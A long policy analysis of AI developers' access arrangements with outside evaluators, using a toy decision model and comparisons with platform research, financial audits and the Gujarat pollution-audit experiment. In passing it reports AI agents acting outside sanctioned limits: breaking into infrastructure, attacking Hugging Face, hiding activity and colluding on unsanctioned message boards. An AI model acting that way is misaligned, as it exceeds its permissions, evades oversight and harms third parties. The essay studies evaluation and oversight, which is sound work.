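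Developers are also free to refuse access. METR lists 22 assessments on its website and marks only three as having no company involvement. Those three covered models that anyone could download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. For nearly all the others, METR relied on a developer's cooperation. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

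Evidence on whether developers choose friendlier evaluators is mixed. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. But Anthropic then gave its deepest access to METR, which had already criticized Anthropic publicly. OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, none of which is known for flattering developers. It also chose Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work.

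Evaluators can make it harder for developers to shop around by all asking for the same terms. In September 2026, a group of them published a letter setting out minimum conditions, including control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it. If the best evaluators keep to these conditions, a developer that wants to avoid the conditions has to hire a less respected evaluator, and its customers may notice. But the letter is not binding, and a large consultancy could take the work without these conditions.

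### A simple model of the decision

Whether credibility makes up for the cost is partly a question of size. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A company grants access if

b − c − qdL ≥ −r

- b is the benefit of the evaluation to the company, including credibility.
- c is the running cost, such as staff time.
- q is the chance that the evaluator finds something damaging.
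- d is the chance that a damaging finding comes out.
- L is the loss to the company if it does.
- r is the penalty for refusing, which could be a fine, lost customers or public suspicion.

Protection raises d. Suppose b is 5, c is 2, L is 20 and r is 0. Suppose also that the evaluator has a 20% chance of finding something damaging at a careful company and a 40% chance at a riskier one. The table shows the value of granting access, which is the left side of the formula.

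| Situation | Careful company (q = 0.2) | Riskier company (q = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak protection: d = 0.25 | 2: grants access | 1: grants access |
| Strong protection: d = 0.75 | 0: just grants access | −3: refuses |
| Strong protection, and b rises to 7 | 2: grants access | −1: refuses |
| Strong protection, and r rises to 3 | 0: grants access | −3: just grants access |

When evaluators have strong legal protection, the riskier company is the first to withdraw access. This is the worst version of the problem, because the public loses outside evaluations of the company it most needs to know about. The number of evaluations may hardly fall, and the published results may even look better because they no longer include that company.

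Raising b to 7 represents the credibility that the company gains by inviting an evaluator it can't silence. This returns the careful company to 2, but the riskier company still refuses because it would need a benefit of 8. Extra credibility is therefore most effective at persuading companies that have little to hide.

When the penalty for refusing is 3, the riskier company grants access because refusing would be just as bad for it. In this model, adding a point to the penalty affects the decision as much as adding a point to the benefits of granting access. But a government can set a penalty, whereas credibility depends on whether customers and investors care who did the evaluation.

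The riskier company could instead narrow the access until the evaluator has only a 20% chance of finding something damaging. If readers don't notice the limits, the benefit stays at 5, the value rises from −3 to 0, and the company can announce that it has welcomed a fully protected evaluator. If readers do notice, the benefit drops to 4, the value is −1, and narrowing the access is no longer worthwhile. So letting an evaluator say publicly what she wasn't allowed to see can make narrowing her access less attractive.

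The model also leaves out a benefit of access, which is that an evaluator who finds a flaw gives the company a chance to fix it before it causes an incident. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's admission that the Hugging Face incident "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". If learning of a damaging flaw early were worth 7.5 to the riskier company, it would grant access even with strong protection and no penalty. If it were worth more than 15, which is the loss of 20 times the 75% chance of disclosure, the riskier company would want the evaluation more than the careful company would. Few executives probably value early warnings that highly before an incident, but more might afterward.

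### When refusal is itself bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published an idea about sellers that is also a reply to this whole line of argument. If a seller could prove that its product is good but doesn't, buyers will infer from its refusal that the product is bad.

Suppose ten companies have safety grades from 1 to 10. Each knows its own grade and can have an evaluator publish it for free. If all ten stay silent, the public assumes each has the average grade, 5.5. Companies with grades from 6 to 10 would then look better if they published. Once they do, the average among the silent companies is 3, so the companies with grades 4 and 5 publish too. This continues until only the worst company is silent, and the public can infer that it is silent because its grade is the lowest.

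If the theory described AI well, stronger protection wouldn't reduce access much. A company that refused a protected evaluator would look as if it had something to hide, and this suspicion would be the penalty r in the model. But the result depends on disclosure doing companies little harm. If the legal bills, staff time and lost secrets from publishing are as bad for each company as losing two grades, the companies with grades 1 to 5 all stay silent. Silence is then less damning, because middling companies stay silent as well as terrible ones.

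The public also has to know that a company refused. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signaled general support for embedded evaluators. But a chief executive can praise the idea for years without the company ever hosting an evaluator or visibly refusing one. The silent exits in METR's Frontier Risk Report made refusal even harder to see.

Some newer contracts let evaluators disclose when a company refuses access. Transluce will report publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, describes a similar right as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI: the right to explain the limits of its work. Readers can draw a much more specific conclusion from learning that a company withheld its training records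 than from learning that it has no evaluator.

They still can't be sure why it withheld them. Safe and unsafe companies can both cite trade secrets, and both will often be telling the truth, so a reasonable customer may not assume the worst. Customers who don't care about outside testing, such as a business that picks the cheapest model regardless of who tested it, won't penalize the company.

### The Hugging Face investigation

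The investigation at OpenAI in July and August 2026 is the best-documented case of a developer deciding how much to show after something went badly wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation's terms in detail.

On July 29 the investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had published a day earlier. These six were about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked the investigators to add the seventh, about whether the benchmark the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehavior.

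OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May, as well as the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13. The investigators agreed not to examine the questions a regulator would probably have started with: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behavior had arisen in training, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate.

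Within these limits, access grew. During the original two-day visit and a second visit on August 5 and 6, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After each visit, they gave OpenAI a report that raised problems with the data, and OpenAI invited them back. For the last visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, found through a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators estimated that their final data covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on that board in the week of the attack. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

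OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of the work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, except where the report noted an omission.

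More worryingly, they admitted in a footnote that they held back because their report might give developers a reason not to invite outsiders after a serious incident. This affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they stand by their substantive claims.

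This is good evidence that evaluators believe legal protection could reduce their access. METR has dealt with developers for years, so its opinion of what might deter them deserves respect. But evaluators' fear of losing invitations doesn't show that a developer has withdrawn one, and OpenAI tripled the length of the visit while the investigators were finding problems.

The right to describe limitations may even have helped the investigators get more data. If OpenAI had refused to share the larger set of transcripts, they could have said in the public report that they had worked from a small selection chosen by the company they were investigating, which would have embarrassed a company trying to show that it was being open. OpenAI may also just have wanted a better report. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis.

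In June, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol remotely, OpenAI could have blocked the whole post. By August, METR had staff inside OpenAI's offices and was subject only to redactions. METR's access and freedom to publish therefore increased together. However, the biggest incident in OpenAI's history happened in between, which weakens the comparison.

The relationship also continued after the report. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research test its monitoring system and signed another agreement with METR in November. However, because the report was written with such care for the relationship, this doesn't show how OpenAI would have reacted to a blunt one. The public had also known about the attack since July, so OpenAI had less to lose from another account of it than from the first news of a danger.

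### The October 2026 negotiations

In the negotiations over embedded evaluation, developers had to decide what they would accept before an evaluator had found anything. Reuters' account relies mostly on two people familiar with the talks. They said that as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control. By October 8, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

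Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and had decided what to publish. A week later it announced an agreement with METR that gives Anthropic no veto.

Anthropic gave METR the deepest access any outside evaluator is known to have had, even as it gave up editorial control. This is the strongest evidence from the AI industry against the argument that developers give less access to evaluators with more editorial freedom. But it is one agreement, and the person who described the earlier demands may have seen only some of the drafts.

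The talks also covered other ways to protect secrets, such as having the company's employees watch the embedded teams as they worked and preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures address leaks directly, so a developer that gets them has less need to control the report. Evaluators may therefore gain more freedom to publish by accepting stricter security.

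That trade also has drawbacks. An engineer is less likely to mention a problem to a visitor while a colleague from the security team is listening. If the ban on working for two developers covered whole organizations rather than individual employees, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the company METR didn't choose might end up with a much weaker one.

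### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI's next agreements fit the argument better, because they gave evaluators fairly good terms for publication but limited access. The company announced on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it would work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Transluce has editorial control over its report. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, where they can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant any further requests.

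However, Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. This looks like the predicted trade of publishing rights for access, since OpenAI might well have withheld those models if Transluce had been free to write about them. It is also possible that OpenAI was protecting an unannounced product and would have shown Transluce the models anyway.

Apollo Research can publish two reports, and OpenAI may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavorable. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this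 was less than METR had proposed.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to the version carried by Head Topics.

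Whether OpenAI reduced access depends on the baseline. It gave the evaluators much less than Altman had pledged in September, perhaps partly because it couldn't control their conclusions. But it gave METR and Apollo Research more than they would have had in an ordinary pre-release test. The case is therefore hard to use as evidence for either side.

### Other explanations

In the autumn of 2026, developers had several reasons to give outside evaluators access that were unrelated to evaluators' rights. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests. The White House accord committed both companies to independent assessment, and the Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating the industry. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced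 its evaluators. OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the accord.

In the model, all of this raises the penalty for refusing. Developers may have accepted freer evaluators in October because turning them away would have looked terrible. If the pressure fades, they could decide next year that a protected evaluator is no longer worth the trouble. The recent agreements are therefore evidence that protection and access can coexist under pressure, but not necessarily that they would without it.

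Another explanation is that Anthropic gave METR both access and freedom to publish because it already trusted METR to be fair and discreet. Anthropic had known METR's staff for years, and it gave up its veto over METR's reports while keeping its right to approve reports by new evaluators. A law can't create that trust, so if one gave every evaluator METR's freedom to publish, Anthropic might keep working with METR and refuse newcomers.

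Expected share offerings could make companies either more or less willing to give evaluators access. Reuters connects the dispute over secrets to the companies' hopes for trillion-dollar valuations. Companies have a reason to keep evaluators out, because a damaging report just before a share sale would be very expensive. But investors might pay more for a company that a credible outsider has examined, and a company that ended an evaluation just before selling shares would face awkward questions.

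Developers can also have security reasons for tightening their terms. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had acted outside the intended testing boundaries during recent cyber evaluations by two outside partners. If OpenAI gives such testers less access in the future, it may be trying to prevent a recurrence, and an observer could mistake this for a reaction to evaluators' freedom to publish.

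The largest gap in the evidence is that failed negotiations rarely become public. Anthropic and OpenAI announced the agreements they signed. But if a developer stopped responding to an evaluator that insisted on full control of its report, neither would have much reason to disclose it, especially if the evaluator wanted to try again. The known cases therefore probably make developers look more tolerant than they are.

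### Measuring developers' willingness

None of these cases directly measures how willing developers are to accept protected evaluators. The Future of Life Institute (2025) came closer when it surveyed companies about external testing. OpenAI answered that it had worked with the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and had given testers early versions of its o3 model. Its answer doesn't show whether it would have done less if the testers had been free to publish everything they found.

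A better survey would show developers two contracts that differed in only one clause, such as an approval right, and ask what access they would grant under each. But developers would have an incentive to exaggerate their reluctance if they thought lawmakers would read the answers. Their behavior after a critical report would be more informative.

Transluce's pilot could provide a small test of this kind. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it intends to host Transluce again in early 2027 for about eight weeks, with access to more models and to information on how test results influence release decisions. The details aren't final, so OpenAI can still change the plan. If Transluce publishes a harsh report and gets the broader access anyway, that would count against the argument. If the second visit is scaled back or never happens, outsiders would want to know what reason OpenAI gave and whether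 Transluce was free to publish it.

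## Evidence from platform, financial and environmental reviews

Social media companies, listed corporations, banks and factories have dealt with outside reviewers for much longer than AI developers have. In some of these fields reviewers gained legal rights, and in others they lost access they had relied on. This history offers some evidence on whether companies admit fewer reviewers when the law protects reviewers better.

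### Facebook and the New York University researchers

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University studied political advertising on Facebook. They helped create Ad Observer, a browser extension that let volunteers share the political ads they saw. Like academics who test a chatbot uninvited, they had no contract with Facebook, which could close their accounts.

In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who collected data through a browser extension. *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021) gave the company's position that the extension scraped data (copied it automatically) in breach of the terms of service, and that some of the data concerned people who had never installed it. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the researchers, disputed this description in *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on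 Facebook to Reinstate Researchers' Accounts* (2021), saying the extension collected only limited, anonymous information from people who had consented.

Facebook had demanded in October 2020, two weeks before the presidential election, that Edelson and McCoy stop by November 30. It closed their accounts eight months after that deadline. The Knight Institute reports that the closures came hours after Edelson told the company that she and McCoy were studying disinformation on the platform on January 6, 2021, the day of the attack on the US Capitol. The timing looks bad, but Facebook says it had objected to the extension before it launched, so it probably didn't invent the complaint about scraping to justify closing the accounts.

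Clark also wrote that the ban was in line with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. Two days later Samuel Levine, who ran the commission's consumer protection bureau, told Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook had by then corrected its claim. But Levine added that the commission doesn't resolve individual disputes between Facebook and others, so the researchers still had no accounts.

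Facebook had offered them another data set on election ads, which Clark called more comprehensive than their own, but they declined it. A month after the ban, the New York Times reported that data Facebook had given a different group of researchers left out about half of its American users. Facebook called this an error and apologized. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the data didn't match a report Facebook had published. Without that second source, he might never have found the mistake. AI evaluators who work from transcripts selected by the developer may likewise be unable to tell what is missing without a second source.

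### The closure of CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle was a tool for tracking which public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook, now Meta, bought it in 2016 and offered it for free, but nobody had a legal right to use it. In 2020 the journalist Kevin Roose used it to publish a daily list of the most popular links posted by American pages. Partisan commentators regularly dominated the list, which CJR's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (2024) describes as an embarrassment for Facebook's executives.

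Meta shut CrowdTangle down on August 14, 2024, about 12 weeks before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes data that CrowdTangle didn't, such as comments and the number of people who viewed a post. But it restricts exports, and Meta admits only academic and nonprofit researchers, which excludes most newsrooms.

*Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) reports on a survey in which 32 of 36 respondents expected the closure to hinder their work. Eleven had applied for access to the new library, and four had received it. The survey is small, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to answer it. Meta's own rule excluded commercial newsrooms, so the evidence for that exclusion doesn't depend on the survey.

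Meta connected the closure to the EU's Digital Services Act, which had given some researchers a right to platform data. Meta's *CrowdTangle* (2024) says the company designed the new library to help it meet new regulatory requirements. If that was the real reason, a law that gave some researchers a right to data led Meta to end a service that many more people had used. An AI developer could respond in the same way to a law that guaranteed access only to licensed evaluators.

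But Meta had other reasons to close CrowdTangle. Platformer's *How CrowdTangle predicted the future* reports that, four years earlier, the tool had begun to exasperate the executives responsible for it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that it gave a misleading picture because it couldn't measure how many people saw a post. The European Commission clearly didn't think the law required the closure. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, partly because it saw no adequate replacement for the tool. Meta then added election dashboards for each EU country but still closed CrowdTangle on schedule.

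### X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

In July 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform after Elon Musk bought it. X accused the center of scraping its site and of using another organization's login to a social media analytics service. It also claimed that advertisers had withdrawn tens of millions of dollars.

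Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit in March 2024 under a California law against suits that punish public debate. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote. X appealed.

The center won this stage of the case in less than eight months, but other researchers had already reacted to the lawsuit. In November 2023, Reuters reported that researchers had canceled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of X, and that most survey respondents feared being sued. X had also ended free access to its data that year, so the lawsuit explains only part of these changes.

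The court's decision gave researchers better legal protection for their criticism, but it didn't give anyone access to X's data. X's terms still prohibited scraping, and from November 2024 they set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who collected more than a million posts in a day in breach of the terms.

### Article 40 and the decision against X

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a two-part legal right to data from very large platforms and search engines.

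The platform must give eligible researchers access to public data, such as posts anybody can see, without undue delay. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and use it to study systemic risks in the EU, but they don't have to work at a university.

A researcher who wants non-public data applies to a national regulator, which sends the platform a request if it approves the project. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must suggest an alternative. Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok* (2025) dates the detailed rules for this route to October 29, 2025. It also gives the maximum fine under the DSA as 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the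 rate the AI Act sets for developers.

X's duty to share public data began in late August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings that December. Two years later, on December 5, 2025, it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes this as the first non-compliance decision under the act. Two of the breaches concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements, and the third concerned researchers' access to public data. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission found that researchers could no longer gather data independently and that X's application process was full of obstacles.

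X had 90 working days to fix its treatment of researchers. Meanwhile X.AI Holdings, a company formed in X's 2025 merger with xAI, asked an EU court to annul the Commission's decision. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) lists eight arguments, most of them about the procedure, the fine and who is liable. In one, the company argues that Article 40 doesn't contain the duties the Commission read into it about the scope and manner of access.

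In July 2026 the European Commission accepted a plan from X. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will screen researchers' applications faster, give eligible researchers public data for free, and drop the contract terms that forbid them to scrape it. An outside auditor will check the changes. The board of national regulators had called the plan as a whole insufficient, and the Commission responded by clarifying several points that X must consider. X has six months, until January 2027, to carry out the plan. That is almost three and a half years after the duty began.

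In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok were also failing to give researchers adequate access (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). More than a year earlier, Meta had presented its new library as a way to comply.

So the right of access mostly moved the dispute to procedure. Platforms could no longer simply refuse, but they could argue about who was eligible, how long screening took and what "access" meant. That is still progress for researchers. When Facebook banned Edelson and McCoy for scraping, they had no such right to invoke. X has now promised to let eligible researchers scrape public data, after a fine and under a regulator's supervision.

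However, three years is too long for a researcher who wants to study an election, and an AI developer would have replaced its model several times by then. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because public posts contain few trade secrets. AI developers would have stronger grounds for objecting to requests for training records than X had for withholding public posts.

### Financial auditors and the clients who replace them

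A company with shares on an American exchange must publish annual accounts audited by an independent accountant. If it doesn't, the SEC can suspend trading in its shares or revoke their registration, and the exchange can delist them. A company that dislikes its auditor can therefore hire another one, but it can't go without an audit.

In 1982 the accounting researchers Chee Chow and Steven Rice found that American companies were more likely to change auditors after a qualified opinion, in which the auditor accepts the accounts only with reservations. But the companies that switched didn't get clean opinions more often the next year than those that kept their auditor.

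A struggling company will often get a bad opinion from any auditor, so that doesn't necessarily mean switching doesn't work. Clive Lennox (2000) therefore estimated which opinions British companies would have received if they had made the opposite choice about switching. He concluded that they would have received unfavorable opinions more often, so shopping for an auditor did help. His conclusion is less certain than one from a direct comparison would be, because it depends on a statistical model of opinions that no auditor gave.

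American rules make it hard for a listed company to hide a change of auditor. The company must announce the auditor's departure within four business days and disclose recent disagreements and any adverse or qualified opinion from the past two years. The former auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. An AI developer usually doesn't have to announce that it has let an evaluator's access run out.

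Auditors of listed companies also have a duty to report illegal acts. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, sets out the steps:

1. If the auditor finds signs of an illegal act, she determines whether one probably occurred. Unless it is clearly inconsequential, she informs management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
2. If the act materially affects the accounts, management fails to put it right, and this would justify resigning or departing from a standard opinion, she reports to the full board.
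3. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and send her a copy of the notice.
4. If she doesn't receive the copy, she must resign or send her report to the SEC within another business day. She must send the report even if she resigns.

Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor over what that report states. This is stronger protection than any AI evaluator has in the United States, and companies still give auditors access because they have no alternative. The duty to report applies to every auditor, so a client can't legally hire one who has agreed to keep quiet.

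Auditors rarely use the procedure. Congress's audit office counted only about 30 reports from 1996 to mid-2003, a period that included the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The threat of a report may have persuaded many companies to act early. Auditors may also have avoided reaching conclusions that would have obliged them to report a paying client.

Companies can avoid a mandatory audit by leaving the public market. Christian Leuz, Alexander Triantis and Tracy Yue Wang (2008) found that more American companies deregistered their shares after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act imposed stricter rules. Some seemed to do this to save money, while insiders at others may have wanted less scrutiny. How easily a company can avoid a mandatory audit thus depends on how easily it can leave the category of companies that must have one. An AI developer couldn't easily leave if the law defined the category by the models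 a company builds, but it might if the law covered only models on sale.

Unlike AI evaluation, accounting has agreed standards and many qualified firms. But Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditors also routinely see sensitive information under controlled terms.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Financial auditors still depend on clients who can replace them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrialized Indian state, to test what happens when such dependence ends.

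Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories. About half kept the old system, and the others got a new one with four parts:

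- Random assignment: the researchers drew an auditor by lot, and the factory had to use that auditor. An auditor could no longer win business by being lenient.
- Central payment: a common fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found. This covered the cost of real measurements and left a modest profit.
- Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which factories would get a second visit.
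- Accuracy bonus: in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The old system was corrupt. Auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for boiler dust, but the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors also favored figures slightly below the limit. With a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter, for example, a reading of 140 would make a factory look legal without looking suspiciously clean.

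| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |
| Factories that submitted an audit, first year | 74% | 70% |
| Factories that submitted an audit, second year | 64% | 70% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from changed incentives, not simply from hiring more honest auditors.

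Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly in wastewater, and the dirtiest factories accounted for most of the drop. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of this drop depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the old system. The drop shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

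The factories got all the parts as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The parts also support one another, since a factory could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no back-checks, and auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency without random assignment.

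The figures on submitted audits matter most for access. A factory that expected an honest auditor had more reason to skip the audit, but factories in the new system didn't skip it noticeably more often. The differences in both years were small enough to be due to chance. With a sample of this size, though, the new system could have reduced the share of factories submitting audits by up to about 12 percentage points in the first year.

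The audits were also mandatory. The regulator could close a factory that didn't submit one and disconnect its water and electricity. Around 10% of the factories had lost a utility connection for some violation in the year before the experiment. Even so, about 30% of factories submitted no audit in a typical year, some because they had closed or claimed that the rule didn't apply to them. Industry had also tried and failed to get the audit requirement abolished in court.

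Gujarat made random assignment of pollution auditors to factories state policy in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the factories nor the regulator's staff can choose them.

AI evaluation would be harder to organize this way. Dust has a legal limit and a standard measuring method, whereas two good evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. The Gujarat experiment had more than 30 audit firms, and each visit took about a day. Only a few organizations can examine a leading AI developer, and they need weeks to learn its systems. Choosing at random among three evaluators, one of which recently worked for the developer, would achieve little. Back-checks seem easier to copy, because a second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests.

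### Protection for the company under review

Lawmakers have also tried protecting companies from the consequences of showing a reviewer something damaging. In the United States, a company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider normally loses the attorney-client privilege for that advice, so people who sue the company can demand the same document. Most federal appeals courts apply this rule even when the outsider is a government agency.

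Since 2006, an exception in 12 U.S.C. 1828(x) has let banks give privileged material to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. For example, a bank can show an examiner its lawyers' memo about overcharged customers without having to give it to the customers' lawyers.

When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began supervising banks in 2011, the law that preserved privilege for documents shared with supervisors didn't mention the new agency, and banks worried that they would lose the privilege if they shared documents with it. Congress added the bureau to the law in December 2012. Nobody seems to have measured whether banks became more open as a result. Supervisors already had broad powers to demand records, so the rule may mainly have prevented arguments over a limited set of documents.

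METR's access at Anthropic excludes privileged information. The rule wouldn't help there, because METR isn't a banking supervisor and Anthropic could lose the privilege by sharing such documents with it. A similar exception for AI might remove that obstacle, but it wouldn't address concerns about trade secrets or bad publicity.

Environmental law offers better evidence on openness. Starting with Oregon in 1993, more than 20 American states passed laws to protect companies that audit their own compliance. Some grant a privilege, which keeps the audit out of court. Others grant immunity, which reduces or cancels penalties if the company reports a violation and fixes it. The federal Environmental Protection Agency also lowers penalties for companies that do this, but it has opposed the privilege.

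A 1998 evaluation by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that the state laws made companies audit themselves more. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) studied reports to the federal agency and found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had immunity. Recent inspections or other enforcement also made disclosure more likely, presumably because companies that expect an inspection have more to gain by disclosing first.

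However, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2004) found that the violations companies disclosed were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself, and often concerned paperwork. Immunity therefore seems to have made companies somewhat more open, especially alongside enforcement, but not much more open about the problems the public would most want to know about. A privilege can even make companies less open, because it lets them withhold a damaging audit from the people they harmed.

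These companies inspected themselves, which is closer to a developer's internal testing than to an evaluation by METR. Still, the studies are a reason to doubt that leniency alone would persuade an AI developer to reveal its worst problems.

### Willingness to admit reviewers and honesty of reports

The social media cases bear most directly on companies' willingness to admit reviewers. Facebook, Meta and X all restricted access that they had been free to refuse, and each had reason to dislike what researchers published. This supports two premises of the argument that protecting evaluators reduces access: companies want to avoid damaging findings, and they use their freedom to refuse access. But none of the three clearly acted because researchers had become better protected. Meta's decision to restrict CrowdTangle comes closest, if Meta's explanation is true, but the new law in that case gave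 researchers a right to data, not protection from retaliation.

The studies of environmental self-audits also concern willingness, but only a company's willingness to report on itself. A bank can't turn its supervisor away, but the banking rule might affect how much the bank shows the supervisor. That effect has not been measured.

Financial auditing and the Gujarat experiment mainly provide evidence about the honesty of reports. Reviewers tend to go easy on a company that can replace them, and they report more truthfully when the company can't choose or pay them. Only Gujarat's figures on submitted audits show whether companies are willing to be audited, and those factories risked closure if they refused. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation of AI relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies, so most AI developers seem closer to Facebook's position in 2021 than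 to that of the Gujarat factories.

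## How access rules could be written

A rule that only forbids developers to punish their critics is easy to get around, because a developer can find a pretext or let the evaluator's contract run out. It is more useful to compare proposed rules by whether a developer can reduce an evaluator's access in response to a protected act, and by what the developer loses if it does. A protected act is something the rules entitle an evaluator to do, such as running an agreed test, publishing a finding or warning an authority.

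### What evaluators have asked for

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, signed the evaluators' open letter of September 2026, according to Reuters. The letter demands control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation for evaluators. These demands depend on one another. Without protection from retaliation, for example, a developer could give an evaluator broad access and full control of her findings, then end the access after her first harsh report.

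The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, already had a standard on independence, access and transparency called AEF-1, which METR staff helped to write, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The Forum has since endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for them. Charnock and colleagues cite the Forum for full editorial control and for their rules on conflicts of interest.

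An evaluator acting alone can find it hard to insist on such terms. SecureBio bases its published principles on AEF-1, but it still works in Anthropic's first tier, where Anthropic has to approve what SecureBio publishes. If SecureBio had refused, Anthropic could have asked another evaluator or skipped the evaluation.

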